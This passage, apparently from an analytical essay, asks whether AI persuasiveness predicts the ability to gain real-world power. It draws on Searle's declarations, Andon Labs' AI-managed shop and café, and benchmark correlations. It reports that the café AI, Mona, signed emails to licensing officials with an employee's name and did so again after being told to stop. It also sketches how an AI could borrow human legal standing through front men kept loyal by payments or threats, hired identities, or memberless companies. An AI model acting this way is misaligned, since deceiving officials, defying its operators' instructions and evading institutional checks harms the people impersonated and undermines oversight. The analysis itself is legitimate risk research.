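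Searle distinguished declarations by their "direction of fit". A description is supposed to match the world, so if a detective's list of what is in a shopper's trolley doesn't match the contents, the detective has made a mistake. With an order, the world is supposed to change to match the words. A declaration has both directions of fit at once, since it changes the world by describing it as already changed.

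Declarations can't change people's rights and duties by themselves. Searle's formula for the rules behind them is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a signature counts as accepting a debt if the signer has the right to borrow and the document meets the legal requirements. The debt then gives the lender a claim and the borrower a duty. For most declarations, the context includes the speaker's position. A customer can't fire a cashier by saying "You're fired", even if the customer is as sincere as the employer and much more eloquent, because the customer doesn't have the employer's authority.

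In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle argued that declarations, or representations that work in the same way, create and maintain all institutional facts except the facts of language itself. If he is right, much of what people call power consists of words that others accept. Most money is an entry in a bank's records, and a company is created when someone files the right documents. A language model's route to such power can be shorter than the objection implies, because the final step may also consist of producing text.

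But institutions also restrict whose documents have legal effect. Searle discusses a California law under which people, partnerships, associations and existing corporations can form a new corporation by signing and filing its founding documents. An AI could draft those documents perfectly, but the law doesn't include it among those who may file them. However intelligent or eloquent it was, it would have to persuade someone eligible to file them, or persuade legislators to change the law.

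Chat experiments don't test whether an AI can carry out steps that need hands or legal standing, but skill at persuasion is still relevant because it may help the AI find someone who can.

### A manager who isn't the employer

Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market and formally employs all the staff. The shop describes itself on its website as San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique, and Luna signs a statement there as "Owner", but that title doesn't make Luna the owner.

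Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and decided whom to hire. Those decisions took effect because Andon Labs had agreed to employ the people Luna chose. Soon after the store opened, Luna wrote that it could "technically" fire them too, though it wouldn't do so lightly.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes events in August 2026, when Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It warned an employee about lateness and arranged extra training, but took no action under the employment contract. Eventually, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit.

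Even then, Luna first proposed a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. A human had to remind it that the employee had already received warnings, and it agreed to dismissal after more prompting. Stan reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires adds that Luna had suggested a conversation as the best way to dismiss the employee, which meant that a human had to do it.

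Andon Labs wrote that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human for the first time. But in Searle's terms, Luna gave advice and Andon Labs made the declaration. The distinction would matter less if a company always followed its AI's advice. When a monarch signs every law that ministers put forward, the ministers govern, even though the monarch keeps the formal power. An AI in the ministers' position could run a company without legal standing of its own, much as in the lever argument.

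Luna wasn't in that position. Its employer, Andon Labs, raised the problem, told Luna where to look and questioned its first answer, so Andon Labs seems to have influenced Luna at least as much as Luna influenced it. Stan quotes Petersson's view that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Luna was then too quick to recommend a replacement. Barmann reports that its candidate might have been underqualified and had missed the first interview.

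A better model might avoid both mistakes. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December 2026, the tablet in the store identified Luna as Claude Fable 5.2. If the new model remembers its own handbook, it may not need prompting next time. But the upgrade doesn't make Luna anyone's employer. Improved models will probably make fewer errors of memory and judgement, but they will still lack legal standing until people change the rules or find a way round them.

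### Borrowed standing

An AI backed by a cooperative company can already get around most of the rules. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows computer programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms, and the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. Andon Labs lent Luna a company card, a lease and its status as an employer, and Luna could then buy stock and recruit staff much as a human manager would. Lichtenberg reports that the company's café in Stockholm passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

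The café's manager, Mona, also dealt with the authorities directly. Many Swedish services require BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to their customers. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona obtained an outdoor seating permit through a police website that didn't require BankID. The website also had no check that the applicant was a person. Mona's first application included its own sketch of the street outside, which it had never seen. The police noticed that the sketch was poor and sent the application back for revision.

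Mona was less open when it wrote to the department that licenses alcohol. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona signed its emails with the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it did so again with another employee's name. An AI can therefore use someone's standing without permission, at least where a plausible email is enough. Officials can revoke a licence when they discover the deception, but the business might already have made many sales under it.

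Institutions can make this harder by asking for a bank identity, a passport or a meeting in person, but an AI could pay somebody to pass the check for it. Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse among the jobs on RentAHuman.ai, including credential fraud and identity impersonation, so a market for physical tasks may also become a way to hire people for the use of their identities.

Once an AI has someone holding assets for it in his own name, it has to keep control of them. When Gorgias said that the businessman would be making money for the speaker, he could assume that the speaker was able to own money and take a thief to court. An AI can do neither, so if its human partner opens a bank account and keeps what is in it, the AI has no legal claim. It would have to keep the partner loyal with persuasion, payments or threats for as long as the money was in his name.

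Human criminals can't ask a court to enforce their agreements either, yet some use front men successfully for years. An AI could offer a front man a steady income, or threaten to reveal what he had already done. A company would be more dependable in some respects, since it doesn't disappear with the money overnight. But it has accountants, directors and a bank, any of whom may ask who is giving the instructions.

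An AI might be able to do without a loyal partner. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that under some US laws, a person could set up a limited liability company, have its operating agreement bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. The company would have no members, but it could still own property and make contracts, and the program would in effect control it. Other lawyers doubt that the courts would accept such a company. If they did, an AI would need to persuade someone only once, to file the papers and leave, although a bank could still refuse to open an account for a company with no members.

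## Whether persuasive skill predicts other abilities

An AI that persuaded someone to set up a company for it would still have to run the company. According to the sample argument, its success at persuasion is a reason to expect that it could. One way to test this is to compare many models and see whether the more persuasive ones also tend to be better at other things.

### How many weaker systems are persuasive too

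Imagine 100 AI systems, 20 of which could build a coalition, so that the prior probability for any one of them is 0.2. Suppose that 19 of those 20 (95 per cent) are persuasive in chat. As in the earlier calculation, the result depends on the rest, here the 80 that couldn't build a coalition. If 80 per cent of them are persuasive as well, that makes 64 systems, and by Bayes' rule the probability that a persuasive system could build a coalition is

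19 / (19 + 64) ≈ 0.23.

If only 20 per cent of them are persuasive, that makes 16 systems, and the probability is

19 / (19 + 16) ≈ 0.54.

Most of the evidence points towards the lower figure of 0.23. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, from March 2026, compared seven models in two surveys. In the first, talking to a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. All four models in that survey were more persuasive than the video, including GPT-4.1, which was well behind the leading models by then. A small open model can also be trained to persuade as well as a much larger one. It would be surprising if all these systems could also hold a coalition together.

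The answer depends on how hard the test of persuasion is. If "persuasive" meant matching champion debaters at the same speed and length, fewer weak systems would qualify, but so would fewer able ones. A harder test is therefore more informative only if it excludes a larger share of the weak systems than of the able ones. The answer also depends on which systems are among the 100. Very old models can neither persuade nor organise, so including them would make persuasiveness look like a good guide, but that wouldn't help anyone judge what one of today's leading models could do.

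### Rankings of the same models

Sorting models into persuasive and unpersuasive ignores differences in degree. If persuasive skill is a good indicator of general ability, more persuasive models should also do better on long tasks and general tests.

The table compares the four models in the second survey, from November 2025. The researchers told each chatbot either just to persuade people or to persuade them with information, then measured the change in the share of people who took its side. The general scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and use an index that Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks (standard tests). *AI Doubling Rate*, a summary of METR's research, lists time horizons for three of the models.

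| Model | Average effect (points) | Told simply to persuade | Told to use information | General score | Time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 146 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 150 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 154 | |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 147 | 1.8 |

Claude was the most persuasive on average, followed by GPT-5 and then Grok, and the order was the same for immigration and the minimum wage. On long tasks, GPT-5 came first, Claude second and Grok third. The two rankings differ only in the order of Claude and GPT-5, but with just three models, a random ranking would match the long-task order at least this closely half the time.

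By contrast, the most persuasive of the four models, Claude, had the lowest general score, and the correlation between the two rankings is −0.4. Four models are too few for this to be evidence that capable models are worse persuaders, because even a perfect match between two rankings of four would happen by chance one time in 24. Epoch AI also scored some of these models with long reasoning switched on, which the survey chatbots may not have used.

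How models rank on persuasion depends heavily on their instructions, and so does the correlation between that ranking and their ranking on long tasks. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model when told simply to persuade and the least persuasive when told to use information. The two rankings match exactly under the first instruction, but their correlation is −0.5 under the second.

The first survey, from August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Grok had the highest general score, about 147 against 137 to 142 for the others, but it and GPT-4.1 were the least persuasive. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 ranked in the same order on persuasion as on general score. Combining the surveys wouldn't give a reliable ranking of all seven models, because the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view in the second survey but not always in the first.

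### Taking money and keeping it

In *AREG*, Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) measured how well eight models persuade and how well they resist persuasion, using the same rules for both. In their Adversarial Resource Extraction Game, one model plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, and another plays a consumer who has just won $100 in a lottery and wants to keep it. They exchange messages for up to ten rounds, and a third model counts money as taken only if the consumer hands it over immediately and without conditions. Every model played every other model five times in each role, for 280 games in total.

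Each model had one rating for taking money and another for keeping it, and both started at 1,500. After each game, the fundraiser's new rating was

old rating + 24 × (share of the money taken − share expected from the two players' ratings).

DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at raising money and fifth at keeping it, while GPT-5.2, which gave away about 4 per cent on average, ranked first at keeping money and fifth at raising it. The rank correlation between the two skills was 0.33, and Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the skills are largely separate. An AI that wanted to accumulate money would need both, as the office shop's losses suggest.

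Eight models are too few to support such a firm conclusion. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.49 to 0.84, so the true relationship could be strong. Using the ratings instead of the ranks gives a correlation of 0.63. Ranking the models by the average share of money they took and lost gives about 0.55, although this overstates GPT-5.2's skill as a fundraiser, because GPT-5.2 was the toughest consumer and never faced itself.

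Sakhawat and Sadab also found no significant relationship between a model's scale and either skill. They measured scale by how much text a model can take in at once and how much it costs to use, and neither is a good measure of ability. Six of the eight models have general ability scores on Epoch AI's index. Among those six, the rank correlation between that score and skill is 0.26 for taking money and 0.54 for keeping it, and neither figure is reliably different from zero. But Llama 3.3, which scores 127 on the index, was rated higher for taking money than GPT-5.2, which scores 152, so a much weaker model can evidently be at least as good at this kind of persuasion.

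All the players were models, and what works on them may not work on people. In the chat experiments, chatbots that wrote more changed people's minds more, but in this game longer messages did slightly worse, if length made any difference. So we can't tell from the game which model would be best at getting money from human donors. The consumers who kept their money had also resisted only other models.

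### Persuading without finding out what someone wants

Some abilities that could help with persuasion would also be useful elsewhere. One is what psychologists call theory of mind, the understanding of other people's beliefs and desires. An AI trying to win over a hesitant ally would benefit from working out what she knows and wants. The same understanding would help it decide whom to approach and what to offer them. If persuading people in chat requires theory of mind, then an AI's success at persuading them is evidence that it has an ability needed to build a coalition.

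*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. A persuader had to get a listener to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affected three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The listener didn't know four of the nine effects. Learning two particular ones would lead the listener to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead to a different choice. In some games the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, while in others it had to ask.

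The listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own values. The table gives the percentage of games in which each persuader succeeded.

| Listener | o3, shown the listener's views | o3, not shown | Humans, shown the listener's views | Humans, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65 | 6 | 22 | 29 |
| Person playing a role | 66 | 51 | 35 | 34 |
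| Person with their own values | 94 | 43 | 54 | 37 |

When o3 had to find out the program's views for itself, it did no better than someone revealing facts at random. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, including ones that hurt its case. The same approach worked with people. When o3 couldn't see the role-players' views, it still persuaded about half of the role-players, even though it asked a question in fewer than half of its games on average.

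This example supports the objection better than Cicero, which won at Diplomacy without being especially persuasive. By contrast, o3 was at least as persuasive as humans but failed at a task that a coalition-builder might face. Its success in chat would have been misleading evidence that it could work out a reluctant partner's aims and plan around them.

The example has limits. The program answered questions honestly but never volunteered anything, while people often mention what they care about without being asked. Potential allies may do the same, so o3's weakness might matter more with a rival who has something to hide. Moore and colleagues also point out that o3 might have failed because it struggled to plan over several steps, not because it misunderstood other minds. The 94 per cent figure also comes from only 18 games.

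GPT-5, a newer model, did much better on a related task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and people between rooms, without persuading them verbally. For example, a model could make Beth wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard by putting it there while she watches, sending her out and then taking it away. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of all tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants.

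On tasks that included a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 48 per cent. Yet Claude had the larger average effect in the persuasion survey. It also did slightly better than GPT-5 when Slater and colleagues asked questions about equivalent stories, passing 81 per cent of them compared with 77 per cent. So neither Claude's persuasiveness nor its correct answers were a good guide to what it could bring about by acting. But this is one comparison between two models, and the characters went wherever the models sent them, whereas a real coalition partner might refuse to leave the room.

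GPT-5's results also give some support to the view that persuasive skill predicts other abilities. GPT-5 was about as good at producing beliefs in others as at answering questions about beliefs, so a model's understanding of other people can be useful in both conversation and planning. If developers keep improving that understanding, persuasion and coalition-building could improve together.

### Why scores rise together

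The broader case for treating persuasion as representative of other abilities is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single underlying dimension accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation.

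Models that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's skill at maths is therefore a reasonable guide to its skill at coding, and its persuasiveness may be a similar guide to its skill at planning.

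The persuasion surveys provide a little direct support for the idea that general progress makes models more persuasive. Both surveys included Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok by 3.2 points in the first survey, and its successor led by 6.0 in the second. Google's lead over Grok rose from 1.4 points to 2.9, and OpenAI went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. All three companies' newer models also had higher general scores than their older ones. However, the surveys differed in other ways, and the margins of error are large.

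Comparing models of very different ages can exaggerate the correlation between persuasive skill and other abilities. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Rankings may differ much more between benchmarks for models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones that someone judging a new system would most want to tell apart.

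Researchers also disagree about how many underlying abilities there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, different studies have found one, two or three, mainly because they included different models and too narrow a range of benchmarks.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the shared dimension. There may be one deep ability that improves performance on everything, as when early language models got better at many tasks just by predicting more text. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may improve them together because customers want them all. The second explanation would weaken the sample argument considerably. A company could work on conversation and coding in the same year, and the new model would be better at both, although neither improvement had helped the other. The model's skill at persuasion would then be weak evidence of any ability the company hadn't worked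 on.

Epoch AI found some evidence for separate abilities. After removing the general dimension, it found a weaker pattern, the "Claudiness" of its title, in which Claude models did well on tasks for agents but worse on vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI connects this to Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Claude models also led both persuasion surveys, but persuasiveness may not belong to this pattern, because GPT-5 came second in its survey despite being the least Claude-like model in the analysis.

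### What a correlation can show

Suppose that persuasion and coalition-building each depend on general ability but have no other connection. If persuasion has a correlation of 0.5 with general ability, and coalition-building has one of 0.8, then in a simple linear model the two skills have a correlation with each other of

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Knowing a child's shoe size would help someone guess her vocabulary, but it would add almost nothing if they already knew her age. Similarly, a developer who already has a model's scores on dozens of benchmarks may learn little more about its other abilities from its skill at persuasion.

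Making a model more persuasive would not necessarily improve its other abilities. One method used in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* was to pick the best of several draft replies, which changed what the listener received without changing the model.

A weak correlation can mislead in the opposite direction, because errors of measurement hide real relationships. If the reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models, then

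observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.8 and the test for each has a reliability of 0.5, researchers would on average observe a correlation of only 0.4. The persuasion surveys may well have low reliability for this purpose, since changing one instruction moved GPT-5 from first place to last.

Testing only leading models can also hide a relationship between persuasive skill and other abilities. Height helps in basketball, but nearly all professional players are tall, so among them height may be only weakly related to points scored. If every model in a comparison understands people well, differences in that understanding won't explain much about which one wins, even if a model without it would always lose.

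An experiment could separate these possibilities better than another ranking. A developer could take one model, train some copies to be more persuasive and others to write better about something unrelated, then have all of them bargain, manage stock and build alliances. If the persuasive copies did better at those tasks than the others, the training would have improved something that persuasion shares with them. If they didn't, that would be much stronger evidence of separate skills than a weak correlation among eight models from seven companies.
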